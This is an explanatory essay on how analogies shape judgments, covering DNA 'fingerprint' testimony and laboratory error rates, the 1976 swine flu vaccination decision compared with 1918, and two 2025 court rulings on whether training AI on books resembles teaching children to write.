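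Harris also wrote that the printed result looked like a supermarket bar code. A scanner reads a bar code the same way every time, but DNA samples can drift by different amounts as they move through the gel that separates them. An analyst may have to decide whether two bands at slightly different heights are really the same band.

Several scientists told Harris that the test could not identify the wrong person, because a badly performed test would give no result. No defence expert disputed this, and Harris accepted it.

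### The blood on Joseph Castro's watch

In 1987 police arrested Joseph Castro for stabbing Vilma Ponce and her two-year-old daughter to death in the Bronx. Castro said the blood on his watch was his own. Lifecodes reported that it matched Ponce's, and its scientists put the odds against a coincidence at 100 million to one, according to King's *DNA Forensic Testing Industry Faces Challenge to Credibility*.

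In *People v. Castro* (1989), the New York Supreme Court, a trial court despite its name, held a twelve-week hearing on whether a jury should see this evidence. The judge accepted that DNA testing could give reliable results but decided that Lifecodes had not tested the blood on the watch properly. At one site, the company had found bands that might have been contamination, and it had not run the further tests that could have settled the matter. It had also tried to determine the sex of the person whose blood it was without running both a male and a female sample for comparison.

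Lifecodes had also used one rule to decide whether two bands matched and another to work out how common the band was. Suppose a laboratory treats bands within 3 millimetres of each other as the same, but counts only people in its database whose bands are within 1 millimetre. If bands are evenly spread, each band will seem three times as rare as it is, and when the frequencies of four bands are multiplied together, the combination will seem 81 times as rare as it is.

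The judge barred the evidence that the blood matched Ponce's but allowed the evidence that it wasn't Castro's. Ruling someone out is easier because it requires only a clear difference between the samples, not an estimate of how common a profile is.

Richard Roberts, a molecular biologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, was one of the scientists who had told Harris that a false match was impossible, and he began the Castro hearing as a prosecution witness. The experts then met outside the courtroom and wrote a joint statement, as Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (2017) recounts, and Roberts returned to testify for the defence that the results at the disputed site were inconclusive. He was able to examine the films himself, whereas a juror who knew only that DNA was like a fingerprint would have had no way to find the fault.

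Castro later pleaded guilty and admitted that the blood was Ponce's. Lifecodes had been right about the match, even though its tests were not good enough to show it.

### Adding laboratory error to coincidence

A laboratory can report a match for an innocent person in two ways. The person may share the profile by coincidence, or the laboratory may make a mistake. Thompson, Taroni and Aitken combine the two chances in *How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA Evidence* (2003). If *m* is the random match probability and *f* is the chance that the laboratory would wrongly report a match between different profiles, then for someone who did not leave the sample

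$$P(\text{reported match}) = m + f(1-m) \approx m + f$$

With *m* at 1 in a billion and *f* at 1 in 1,000, this comes to 0.001000001, nearly all of it from the error rate.

Calculating how much a reported match should change someone's mind starts with the prior odds, which are the odds before the DNA evidence that the suspect left the sample. If the laboratory always reports a true match, dividing the prior odds by *m* + *f* gives the posterior odds, which take the match into account. Prior odds of 1 to 1,000 might describe a man whom the police found by searching a database and have little other reason to suspect.

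| Prior odds | Chance of a laboratory false positive | Posterior odds | Probability that he left the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | None | 1,000,000 to 1 | 99.9999% |
| 1 to 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 1 to 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 to 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 2 to 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,000 to 1 | 99.95% |

The third row is like a laboratory testing 1,001 men, one of whom left the blood. It would report a match for the guilty man and, on average, for one of the thousand innocent men, so a man with a reported match is as likely to be innocent as guilty. Changing the random match probability from 1 in a billion to 1 in a trillion would make almost no difference, although the second number sounds far more impressive in court.

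Error matters much less when there is other good evidence, as the last row shows. It also matters less when the profile is common. If 1 in 1,000 people share the profile, raising the false positive rate from zero to 1 in 10,000 lowers the posterior odds in the database case only from 1 to 0.91.

In the fourth row of the table, the laboratory has a false positive rate of 1 per cent, yet the reported match is probably wrong. Thompson, Taroni and Aitken use the term "false positive fallacy" for the mistaken belief that such a laboratory must be right about 99 per cent of its reported matches.

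To judge how often an innocent person would be reported as a match, jurors need a figure that combines the chance of a coincidental match with the rate of laboratory error. In Why Evolution Is True's *Errors in forensic DNA testing are still pervasive* (2018), a geneticist who used to testify about laboratory error recalls that prosecutors called the two rates "apples and oranges" that nobody could combine. The rates do have different causes, and analysts estimate them differently, but neither difference prevents combining them.

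A medical test would have been a better analogy. Teaching notes from the University of Washington's *Summer Institute in Statistical Genetics* compare a DNA match to a positive test for a rare disease. Many people know that such tests can be wrong, and when a disease is rare, most positive results may be false even if the test is good. This comparison includes both the error rate and the prior odds, which the fingerprint comparison leaves out. It also has a flaw that is easy to miss, because doctors can count how many people have a disease, but nobody can look up the odds that a particular suspect left a bloodstain.

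Koehler (1996), in *On Conveying the Probative Value of DNA Evidence*, prefers to compare the laboratory to an eyewitness. Jurors treat a witness's identification of a robber as a report that may be mistaken, and he thinks they should treat a DNA match the same way. He applies this reasoning to O. J. Simpson's 1995 murder trial. Jurors there heard at least 76 match statistics in one afternoon, ranging from 1 in 1 to 1 in a trillion, and the defence argued that the police had planted some of the blood. A juror who put the chance of this at 20 per cent could regard the match as at most five times as likely if Simpson had been at the scene as if he had not, however rare the profile.

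### Two reports and a false conviction

The National Research Council, which advises the US government, reported on DNA evidence in 1992 and 1996. The 1992 report called for blind tests of laboratories, in which analysts do not know that a sample is a test, and said that juries must hear the resulting error rates. The 1996 report played down the need for such tests. It argued that nobody can reliably work out the chance of error in a particular case, that general error rates should not be combined with match probabilities, and that the best safeguard was to let the defence have the sample retested. The 1992 report also recommended deliberately cautious population statistics, which the 1996 report considered unnecessary.

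The 1996 argument about error is partly right, because a jury needs to know about errors that could have produced the match in its own case, and some kinds are unlikely in some cases. For example, a laboratory is very unlikely to swap the suspect's sample with the crime sample if it tested them years apart, as often happens in a database search. But Koehler replies that people who set aside the general error rate nearly always do so to claim a lower one, and not every laboratory can be better than average. The tests he analysed, from dozens of laboratories between 1988 and 1994, gave false match rates between one in several hundred and one in several thousand. These figures are too old to describe today's laboratories, but experts at the time were still testifying that false matches could not happen.

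A laboratory's own test record is seldom long enough to show how often it makes mistakes. Koehler calculates that after ten tests without a mistake, one can be 95 per cent confident only that the error rate is below 26 per cent. After a hundred, the limit is 3 per cent. By the same method, it would take about 3,000 tests without a mistake to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. A study for the US Department of Justice estimated that giving two blind tests a year to each of 150 laboratories would cost between $450,000 and $3 million annually, and its directors recommended postponing the programme. Even if no laboratory made a mistake, the programme would need ten years to reach 3,000 tests in total.

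Without such figures, some courts treated laboratories with no known errors as if they had made none. In 1995, a judge in Virginia refused to let Koehler testify about mistakes in proficiency tests because there was no evidence that the state's own laboratory had made any.

A misread DNA sample helped convict Timothy Durham of raping an eleven-year-old girl in Oklahoma. In 1993 a jury found him guilty, although eleven witnesses had placed him in another state, and he was sentenced to 3,000 years in prison. The prosecution relied on the girl's identification, a hair that looked similar to his and a DNA match. Thompson, Taroni and Aitken explain that the laboratory had not fully separated the rapist's DNA from the girl's. Some of her genetic variants, combined with some of the rapist's, looked like a single man's profile that matched Durham's. Later tests excluded him, and he left prison in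 1997.

Here the fingerprint comparison hides the fact that two people's DNA can combine into what looks like a third person's profile, whereas two overlapping fingerprints usually still look like two fingerprints. Retesting eventually freed Durham, which supports the 1996 report's recommendation, but another analyst could have misread the same mixture the same way. Retesting also cannot detect contamination that happened before anyone divided the sample.

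### What people believed about fingerprints

Laboratory error is a different problem for the analogy, because fingerprint examiners make mistakes too. The comparison misled people about error largely because they overestimated how reliable fingerprint evidence is, much as the students Gentner and Gentner studied had misunderstood water tanks.

Fingerprint examiners traditionally reported that two prints came from the same finger, that they did not, or that the comparison was inconclusive. They gave no probability of error, even though the match rests largely on the examiner's judgment, as Koehler and colleagues point out in *Science, Technology, or the Expert Witness*. The earliest research on fingerprint error rates that Thompson, Kaasa and Peterson cited in *Do Jurors Give Appropriate Weight to Forensic Identification Evidence?* (2013) was from 2005, twenty years after Jeffreys borrowed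 the word "fingerprint" for DNA. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched an Oregon lawyer to a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings.

When Harris compared the two methods, nobody had good measurements of how often fingerprint comparison went wrong. Lawyers who likened DNA to a fingerprint meant that DNA evidence was rarely wrong. They could have used the same analogy to explain that a person compares two patterns and sometimes makes a mistake.

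### What mock jurors make of the numbers

Researchers have varied the numbers, wording and teaching aids given to jurors, but none of the experiments described here compared the fingerprint analogy with a plain description. *Can Comics Help Juries Understand Complex DNA Evidence?*, in Criminal Legal News, describes a recent study that tried comics. Experiments that vary an expert's analogy seem to be scarce, so there is little direct evidence of how much harm the word "fingerprint" did. The existing experiments do show how jurors handle the information the word leaves out.

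Many people confuse the chance of a coincidental match with the chance that the suspect is innocent. An expert in the Simpson case testified that about 1 in 200 people had the blood characteristics found in some drops near the bodies. About 40,000 people in Los Angeles County shared those characteristics, so the testimony did not make it 99.5 per cent likely that the blood was Simpson's.

Koehler found that wording can encourage or discourage this mistake. He gave two groups of mock jurors the same statistics. One group heard them as percentages, such as 0.1 per cent, emphasising the suspect's chance of matching by coincidence. The other heard them as frequencies, such as 1 in 1,000, emphasising how many other people would match. Times Higher Education reported that 56 per cent of the first group thought the defendant was 99 per cent likely to be the source of the DNA, compared with 10 per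 cent of the second. Since the emphasis changed along with the numbers, the result does not show which mattered more.

In *Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics*, Thompson and Newman (2015) tested how 541 American adults responded to three ways of describing a forensic match. Participants read about a man accused of sexual assault. The evidence was either DNA on a tap or a shoeprint on a waxed floor. An expert described the match using a random match probability, a likelihood ratio (how many times more likely the result would be if the suspect were the source than if he were not) or a phrase such as "very strong support". The strength of the evidence was either moderate, equivalent to 1 in 100, or very strong, equivalent to 1 in a million.

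Participants rated their understanding of the evidence at 6.03 out of 7 on average, yet 64 per cent accepted at least one of two statements that confused the rarity of the match with the chance that the suspect was the source. The share was 86 per cent among those given a likelihood ratio, 78 per cent among those given a match probability and 26 per cent among those given the phrase. The last group had heard no numbers and so had less reason to accept a false statement containing one, which means the phrase was not necessarily clearer. Conviction rates also depended more clearly on the strength of the evidence when the expert gave a match probability.

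The type of evidence mattered even when the statistics were the same. After the DNA match, 24 per cent of participants voted to convict, compared with 10 per cent after the shoeprint match. On one of the study's two scales, the DNA evidence raised participants' estimated odds of guilt about a hundredfold and the shoeprint about tenfold. The difference may reflect DNA's reputation, which the fingerprint comparison probably helped to build. But participants also thought a false match was less likely with DNA, and by their own estimates they gave the DNA about the right weight, so treating it as stronger evidence was not necessarily a mistake.

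That seems to contradict the fear that DNA evidence overwhelms juries, as does other research. Nance and Morris, in *Juror Understanding of DNA Evidence*, found that jurors tended to give a match too little weight. Thompson, Kaasa and Peterson found that people from a jury pool generally gave it about the right weight, but too much when laboratory error was likely. These findings are compatible because a juror can give a match less weight than a 1 in a trillion chance of coincidence would justify, and still give it too much if the laboratory makes a mistake once in a hundred tests.

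### A weaker kind of DNA

An experiment with mitochondrial DNA, a less familiar kind, came closer to testing a comparison. This DNA lies outside the cell's nucleus and passes from a mother to her children, so everyone in the same maternal line normally shares it. Laboratories can get it from a few hairs, but it identifies people much less precisely than nuclear DNA, the kind they usually test.

In *Science in the Jury Box*, Hans, Kaye and colleagues (2007) showed a filmed trial to 480 people called for jury service in Delaware, who then deliberated in groups of eight. In the trial, the defendant's mitochondrial DNA matched that of two hairs in a bank robber's sweatshirt. Experts and lawyers on both sides compared mitochondrial DNA with the more familiar nuclear DNA and explained that mitochondrial DNA was less precise.

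Before deliberating, 89 per cent of the jurors knew that nuclear DNA was better than mitochondrial DNA at proving identity. The researchers had mentioned a half-brother who shared only the defendant's father, without explaining why he could not be the source. After deliberating, 90 per cent correctly ruled him out. Before the trial, 64 per cent of the jurors rated DNA evidence in general as extremely reliable, but afterwards only 35 per cent rated the mitochondrial evidence as very or extremely reliable.

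Some jurors took the difference too far. *Statistics in the Jury Box*, by Kaye, Hans and colleagues, reports that 40 per cent agreed that the evidence was completely irrelevant because other people could also have left the hairs. Even on the defence expert's figures, the evidence narrowed about 29,000 white men in the area to 57, which is relevant, though far from proof. Hans and colleagues suggest that the comparison with nuclear DNA made a useful match look weak. But the comparison may not have been the main cause, because the defence lawyer also argued that the match was irrelevant and every jury saw the same trial.

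### Attempts to correct jurors

Cross-examination did not prevent the mistakes in Thompson and Newman's experiment. Every participant read that the expert had admitted the possibility of a coincidence, a laboratory error or planted evidence, and that his statistic covered only coincidence. They still thought a laboratory error was less likely when the matching profile was rare, even though a technician is just as likely to switch the labels on two tubes when the profile is common. They seem to have treated the statistic as a measure of how reliable the whole test was. Because every participant read the cross-examination, the study cannot show whether it helped.

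Opposing experts had mixed success in the Delaware trial. The defence expert explained that the FBI had counted only exact matches when estimating how many men in the area could have left the hairs. Because one person's mitochondrial DNA can vary slightly, the FBI would also have been unable to exclude men whose DNA differed at a single point. Including them raised the estimate from 6 to 57. The prosecutor answered that this was irrelevant because the defendant's own DNA showed no such variation. This argument was wrong because the question was how many other men might fit. About two-thirds of the jurors gave the right answer afterwards, but in the recorded deliberations several repeated the prosecutor's argument, and nobody in those groups could ask the expert to settle it.

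Deliberation slightly raised the average score on eight factual questions, from 5.6 to 5.8. The US Department of Justice article *Can Jury Trial Innovations Improve Juror Understanding of DNA Evidence?* (2006) reports that jurors who could take notes and also received a notebook with the experts' slides and a glossary did better after deliberating than those who could only take notes. A glossary can help jurors remember what an expert said, but it won't tell them an error rate that nobody mentioned.

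Telling jurors the laboratory's error rate may not help the defence. Nance and Morris found that when this information made any difference, it made people more willing to convict. Perhaps some of them had imagined a higher rate and were reassured by the real one. If so, knowing the rate may have helped them judge the evidence better.

Mock jurors in *The Innocent v The Fickle Few* returned fewer guilty verdicts when a judge's instructions included considering all possible explanations of the evidence. This was an improvement only if too many had been voting guilty before, and the instruction will not help a juror who has never heard that two people's DNA can look like one person's.

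The Castro hearing worked better than any of these methods and kept the bad evidence from the jury altogether. But it was a judge, not a jury, who heard the twelve weeks of testimony, and the scientists who testified could examine the laboratory's work.

### DNA testimony since then

Higher courts took longer to deal with the problem. In *Wesley*, a majority of New York's highest court upheld the use of DNA evidence. According to LexPlug's *People v. Wesley*, a concurring opinion faulted the original hearing for relying too heavily on experts with a commercial interest in the technology. The US Supreme Court later considered DNA testimony in *McDaniel v. Brown*. A National Academies case study says the court found that the testimony had wrongly equated the random match probability with the chance that the DNA was or was not the defendant's, and had understated the chance that one of his brothers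 would match.

Every US jurisdiction now admits DNA evidence, according to the National Academies' *Reference Guide on DNA Identification Evidence*. Profiles cover more sites than they did in the 1980s, so a coincidental match between two clean samples from unrelated people is rarely a serious concern. Laboratories now also test traces that may contain DNA from several people. These mixtures are harder to interpret, and some laboratories use software to work out how strongly the result points to a suspect.

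In 2025 a Maryland judge held a hearing on one such program, TrueAllele, in a case about a fatal stabbing. Slides from Cybergenetics, which makes the program, show a match statistic of 419 million for DNA from under the victim's fingernails. The judge admitted the evidence despite the objection, also recorded in the slides, that nobody had tested the program on a mixture like this one, in which one of three people contributed ten times as much DNA as each of the others.

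The objection was about whether the program had been tested under the conditions in which the laboratory used it. The judge in *Castro* had asked the same about Lifecodes 36 years earlier. The old formula also still applies, so if there were a 1 in 1,000 chance that a mistake had produced the match, a statistic of 419 million would be worth no more than one of about 1,000. A juror in such a case would need to ask how often the program and the laboratory report a match for someone whose DNA is not in the mixture.

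## The 1976 swine flu decision and the comparison with 1918

In March 1976, US officials had to decide whether to vaccinate the whole country against swine flu. Their experts told them that the probability of a pandemic was "unknown", so they had no number to weigh, unlike jurors considering DNA evidence. They also heard a comparison with the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans. President Gerald Ford approved the programme and more than 40 million people were vaccinated, but no pandemic occurred.

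The next health secretary, Joseph Califano, asked two Harvard professors to find out what had happened. In *The Swine Flu Affair*, Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) reconstructed the decision from official files, press reports and interviews, and tried to get at least three people's accounts of each meeting. The interviews took place after the decision had become an embarrassment, so the people interviewed may overstate their earlier private doubts a little.

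### The outbreak at Fort Dix

In January 1976, many recruits at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey, developed respiratory infections. One of them refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. On 12 February the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified the virus in his body and in three other recruits as swine flu. Further tests raised the number of men known to be sick with swine flu to 13 and suggested that as many as 500 recruits had caught the virus.

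Experts believed that a virus similar to the one found at Fort Dix had caused the 1918 pandemic and most human influenza in the decade after it. Since then, that virus had lived in pigs, so hardly anyone under 50 had antibodies to it. The Fort Dix virus also had different surface proteins from the strain then infecting people, and similar changes had come just before the pandemics of 1957 and 1968. Gaydos, Top and colleagues (2006) add in *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976* that some evidence suggested pandemics came in cycles. The virologist Edwin Kilbourne had just warned in the *New York Times* that they arrived every eleven years.

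However, the virus did not seem to be spreading. By early March, searches elsewhere in New Jersey, at other army camps and abroad had found no other human outbreak. Even at Fort Dix, the ordinary flu strain had displaced the swine virus.

### How the comparison changed on its way to the president

The CDC's advisory committee on immunisation met on 10 March. Manufacturers needed a decision soon because growing influenza vaccine in hens' eggs takes months. The committee agreed that a pandemic was possible, that manufacturers should make the vaccine and that someone should plan how to give it.

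Nobody at the meeting said how likely a pandemic was. When Neustadt and Fineberg asked afterwards, most members seemed to have privately put the chance between 2 and 20 per cent, though Kilbourne had thought it very likely. Few had expected anything as severe as 1918. Antibiotics could now treat the bacterial pneumonia that had killed many of the victims, and the virus had been mild when it last infected people, in the 1920s, though no one could promise it would be mild again.

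Three days later the CDC's director, David Sencer, wrote a memo recommending vaccine for all 213 million Americans. For each stage from the committee to Congress, the table shows the two claims: how likely a pandemic was and how bad it would be.

| 1976 | Source | How likely | How bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March | Committee members' private views | Mostly 2 to 20 per cent | Probably milder than 1918 |
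| 13 March | Sencer's memo | "Strong possibility" | Virus related to one that killed 450,000 Americans |
| 15 March | Health Secretary David Mathews, to the budget director | Certain | One million American deaths |
| 24 March | Ford's public announcement | "Very real possibility" | "No one knows exactly how serious" |
| April | Assistant Secretary for Health Theodore Cooper, to Congress | "Strong possibility" | Virus related to one that killed about half a million |

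The biggest change came on 15 March, when Sencer and a colleague met Mathews. Mathews asked for the probability, and the colleague answered "Unknown". Mathews later explained that he took this to mean more than zero. He thought that was enough to require action, because no politician could tell voters after a disaster that the odds had seemed too low to bother. Later that morning, Mathews wrote that the country "will see a return of the 1918 flu virus". His figure of a million deaths was roughly the 1918 toll doubled to account for population growth.

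Ford was more careful in public than Mathews had been in private, so the claim did not grow stronger at every step. The Office of Management and Budget's *Swine Influenza Program Meeting* (1976), a briefing for Ford's discussion on 22 March, referred only to a possible outbreak and allotted half an hour to the subject. But Ford had no estimate of how likely a pandemic was, and everyone was thinking of 1918. Mathews had given Ford a new history of that pandemic, and Cooper had grown up with his father's stories of people dying so fast that troops had to bury them.

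On 24 March Ford met a group of scientists that included Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the rival developers of the polio vaccines. He asked for a show of hands, and every hand went up. He asked for objections, then offered to hear doubts privately in the Oval Office, but nobody spoke up. One of the experts later told Neustadt and Fineberg that he regretted not saying they should wait until the threat was real. Russell Alexander, the committee member who had argued most clearly for waiting, had not been invited. Ford announced the programme that afternoon with Salk and Sabin beside him.

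### The vaccination and the halt

Congress quickly approved $135 million for the programme, which planned to give each person one dose. In June, trials showed that one dose worked poorly in children. Insurers then refused to cover the manufacturers, who would not bottle the vaccine until Congress made the government responsible for claims.

Vaccination finally began on 1 October. Ten days later, three elderly people with heart conditions died in Pittsburgh soon after being vaccinated at the same clinic, and nine states suspended the programme. Tests found nothing wrong with the vaccine. A CDC official explained, as he could have done before the programme started, that about 10 to 12 of every 100,000 people in their early seventies die each day, so a few were bound to die just after being vaccinated.

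The next problem was linked to the vaccine. In November, a Minnesota doctor reported that a vaccinated patient had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare illness that can cause paralysis and occasionally death. By 14 December the CDC knew of 54 cases in ten states, 30 of them in vaccinated people. Cooper suspended the programme two days later.

According to *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza*, early data suggested that the syndrome was about seven times as common among vaccinated people. By January the estimate was eleven times, but the risk was only about 1 in 105,000, and the risk of dying about 1 in 2 million. Such a small risk would hardly have mattered during a pandemic, but by December there had been only one human case that autumn without a direct link to pigs, so the vaccine had almost nothing to protect people from.

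### How likely and how bad

Calling swine flu "another 1918" implied both that a pandemic was likely and that it would be as deadly as the one in 1918, but these claims rested on different evidence. The main reason to expect a pandemic soon was that those of 1957 and 1968 had each followed a change in the virus like the one at Fort Dix. *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008* describes both as far less devastating than 1918. An official who compared swine flu with 1957 could have thought a pandemic just as likely but expected about 60,000 American deaths instead of a million.

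A simple calculation keeps the claims apart. Let *p* be the chance of a pandemic, and *q* the chance that a pandemic, if it came, would be as bad as Mathews feared. If the only alternative is a pandemic like that of 1957, the expected number of deaths without a vaccine is

$$p\,[\,q \times 1{,}000{,}000 + (1-q) \times 60{,}000\,]$$

Each expert gave Neustadt and Fineberg only one figure, and some may have applied it to spread and severity separately. The table therefore uses 2 and 20 per cent for both.

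| Chance of a pandemic | 2% chance it is as bad as feared | 20% chance | Certain to be as bad as feared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,600 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| 20% | 15,800 | 49,600 | 200,000 |
| Certain | 78,800 | 248,000 | 1,000,000 |

Mathews's note corresponds to the figure in the bottom right corner, which is more than 600 times the one in the top left. Raising the chance of a pandemic from 2 to 20 per cent multiplies the expected deaths by ten, while raising the chance that a pandemic is severe by the same amount multiplies them by only about three, because even a mild pandemic kills many people. Within the range the experts had in mind, the chance of a pandemic, which nobody would give Mathews or Ford as a number, therefore mattered more than the chance that it would be severe.

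Suppose that vaccinating 200 million people would prevent half of these deaths. In the bottom right corner, the programme would save lives overall unless the vaccine killed more than 1 in 400 people. In the top left, the limit is about 1 in 250,000. No one knew the true rate in March, but on the later estimate of 1 in 2 million, vaccinating everyone would have caused about 100 deaths and prevented about 800 on average. So even on the lowest estimates, vaccination was better than doing nothing, if only deaths count.

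The answer is less clear if money counts too. Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976) estimated that an epidemic could cost more than $6 billion if nobody tried to prevent it. If the loss is $6 billion, a 20 per cent chance of an epidemic means an expected loss of $1.2 billion, about nine times the $134 million that Sencer's plan would cost. A 2 per cent chance means an expected loss of $120 million, so the plan would not pay for itself even with a perfect vaccine.

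Assuming a 10 per cent chance of an epidemic, Schoenbaum and colleagues found that offering the vaccine to everyone would not bring the greatest net benefit. A programme for adults aged 25 and over would be worthwhile if more than 59 per cent accepted. In an August poll, 53 per cent of Americans said they intended to be vaccinated. By December, 40 million had been vaccinated, only a little over a quarter of all adults.

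### Was it a reasonable gamble?

Ford told Neustadt and Fineberg that "you ought to gamble on the side of caution". It can be right to act on a small chance of a very large loss, just as it can be right to insure a house that never burns down. Sencer and Millar (2006), who had run the programme, defend it on similar grounds in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*. They argue that if swine flu had spread, the benefit of the vaccine would have far outweighed the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome. They had reputations to protect, but the calculation above supports their argument.

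But the insurance argument compares vaccinating everyone only with doing nothing. The government could also have made the vaccine at once, stored it, and started vaccinating if a second outbreak appeared. The two-week deadline in Sencer's memo came from the need to order eggs, so it applied only to making the vaccine. Sencer treated making the vaccine and using it as one decision, which left Ford's staff almost no time to consider its use. A White House aide did ask about producing the vaccine first and deciding how to distribute it later, but someone at the health department told him that air travel would spread the virus too fast.

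Timing was a serious objection to stockpiling the vaccine. The vaccine took about two weeks to give protection, while influenza makes people ill within days of infection. CDC officials also expected most vaccination programmes to take two or three months, by which time a pandemic would already be widespread. *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century* (Kilbourne, 2006) still defends immediate vaccination over stockpiling as the best use of the science available.

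Neustadt and Fineberg thought that the CDC had been too pessimistic about how fast people would work in an emergency. Its staff study assumed, for example, that clinics would close on Sundays. One state commissioner claimed that he could have vaccinated everyone within reach in six weeks, but the emergency never happened, so his claim was never tested. Alexander had another reason to think there would be time. He wrote to Sencer in April that in 1918 there had been a longer warning before the first severe wave. If he was right, the comparison with 1918 that made officials hurry also gave them a reason to wait.

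Based on expected deaths alone, stockpiling the vaccine was better than vaccinating early only if the stockpile could be used fairly quickly. In the case in the top left corner of the table, a stockpile that saved half as many lives as early vaccination would mean about 400 more deaths from flu and about 100 fewer from the vaccine. But in March nobody could rule out a more dangerous side effect, and Alexander thought doctors should be cautious about putting foreign material into 200 million people.

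The case for a review date is stronger, because the chance of a pandemic fell with each month without an outbreak. Suppose that by the autumn the chance of a pandemic had dropped to 1 in 1,000, and the chance that a pandemic would be severe was 2 per cent. Vaccinating everybody would then prevent 40 of about 80 expected deaths but cause 100. A person could accept this and still think Ford was right in March.

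Sabin changed his mind in this way in June, when there was no swine flu anywhere. He argued for a stockpile and for volunteers trained to vaccinate their neighbourhoods at short notice, but the advisers voted to continue with mass vaccination. Ford could not update his view in the same way, because experts who had called the probability "unknown" in March could still call it "unknown" in July. If they had said 10 per cent in March, he could have asked in July whether it was still 10 per cent.

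### What research on officials' analogies found

Officials rely on analogies especially heavily when they have to decide quickly. *The Role of Analogies in Crisis Decision Making* explains that an analogy cuts short the search for information and often leads people to underestimate how much the new crisis differs from the old one. Its examples include comparisons between the 2020 coronavirus pandemic and the 1918 flu pandemic.

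The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied such comparisons in *Analogies at War* (1992), which examines the American decisions of 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send ground troops to the South. He argues that analogies help officials with six diagnostic tasks: defining the situation, judging what is at stake, finding a possible response, and assessing each response's chance of success, morality and dangers.

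Khong found that the Korean War was the most influential analogy in 1965. It suggested that the United States could stop a communist takeover by fighting, but that pushing too hard might provoke China. He thinks this helps explain why President Lyndon Johnson chose gradual escalation over both withdrawal and a much heavier attack.

George Ball, a senior State Department official, objected that Vietnam differed from Korea. In the Korean War, South Korea had a stable government and faced an open invasion, and the United States fought with United Nations backing. His colleagues heard these objections but kept the analogy, like the medical students who knew that blood vessels stretch but did not change their conclusions.

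Some historians suspect that officials choose a policy first and then look for an analogy to justify it. Khong answers that officials used the same analogies in private as in public, and that the analogies fit the particular options they chose. This is good evidence that the analogies mattered, but archives can't show what Johnson would have done without them.

The 1918 comparison covered only part of Khong's list. It gave officials a sense of what they might be facing, what was at stake and why inaction would be wrong. But nobody had an effective influenza vaccine in 1918, so officials could not use the comparison to judge whether mass vaccination would work or what its dangers were. They seem to have relied on a comparison with polio for that. Neustadt and Fineberg considered this a poor comparison because polio vaccine gave lasting protection against a well-understood disease, whereas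 influenza changes often and a vaccine protects for about a year.

Richard Neustadt later worked with the historian Ernest May on a method for checking such comparisons, which they published in *Thinking in Time* (1986). The official first sorts what people are saying about the present situation into what is known, what is unclear and what they merely presume. He then lists the likenesses and differences between the present and the past case. For swine flu in March 1976, the first step might have produced this:

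| Known | Unclear | Presumed |
|---|---|---|
| The virus had spread between people at Fort Dix | Whether it would spread elsewhere | A new strain leads to a pandemic |
| One of 13 sick recruits had died | How severe it would be | Pandemics come about every eleven years |
| Searches had found no other human outbreak | How often the vaccine would do harm | A stockpile would be too slow |

A list of likenesses between 1976 and 1918 would include a related virus, many young adults without immunity and an outbreak among soldiers. The differences would include antibiotics, a vaccine and no known spread beyond one camp. Anyone who had made these lists would have found it hard to write, as Mathews did, that the 1918 virus "will" return.

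But the method depends on putting each statement in the right column, and an official may need an expert to do that. Leading influenza specialists believed that pandemics always followed such changes in the virus, so they might have told Mathews to list this as known. The eleven-year cycle would have been easier to challenge. Neustadt and Fineberg cite a historical review that found ten definite pandemics in 250 years, at intervals of 10 to 49 years.

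Neustadt and May illustrate their method with decisions whose outcomes they already knew, including the swine flu decision. Their examples show what an official might have noticed, but the important difference is much easier to see afterwards. A fair test would have to give the method to some officials and not others before anyone knew the outcome.

Officials also can't tell from a list of likenesses and differences when to change course. Neustadt and May recommend asking what new evidence would make people change their plan ("Alexander's question"). According to a reporter who was there, Alexander asked the committee a version of this on 10 March and got no answer. He gave his own answer in his April letter to Sencer, writing that if no significant outbreak had appeared by September, there would still be time to be cautious.

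## Judges comparing AI training with teaching schoolchildren to write

Judges usually have to explain their decisions in writing, so when one relies on an analogy, another can quote it and say what is wrong with it. In June 2025, two federal judges in California disagreed in this way over whether training an AI model on books is like teaching children to write.

Both judges were applying fair use, a rule in US copyright law that sometimes lets people copy a work without permission. Courts weigh at least four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it was copied, and the effect on the market for it. Purpose and market usually matter most. On purpose, a judge mainly asks whether the copying is "transformative", meaning it serves a different purpose from the original instead of replacing it. On the market, the judge asks how much the original's sales would fall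 if everyone could copy in this way, because authors who cannot sell their books have less reason to write them. A defendant who loses can often keep copying by paying for a licence.

### The comparison and the reply

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic for copying their books to train its Claude models. The company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, and later bought millions of printed ones, cut off their bindings and scanned them. In his *Order on Fair Use* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 23 June 2025), Judge William Alsup held that training on the books was fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not.

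The authors themselves had introduced the comparison with human learners, arguing that training a model on their books was like training a person to read and write, so they should be able to forbid it. Alsup thought the comparison helped Anthropic instead. People may have to pay to get a book, he wrote, but it would be "unthinkable" to charge them again each time they remembered it or drew on it in their own writing.

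Alsup used the comparison again when he considered the effect on the market. The authors said that trained models would produce an explosion of works competing with theirs, and Alsup assumed that they were right. But he thought this was like complaining about teaching schoolchildren to write well, which would also lead to more competing works. In his view, copyright law exists to encourage original writing, not to protect authors from competition.

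Two days later, Judge Vincent Chhabria of the same court, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, decided *Kadrey v. Meta*. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. In his *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), Chhabria quoted Alsup's comparison and called it an "inapt analogy". He wrote that teaching children to write is "not remotely like" making a product that lets one person generate countless competing works with very little time or creativity.

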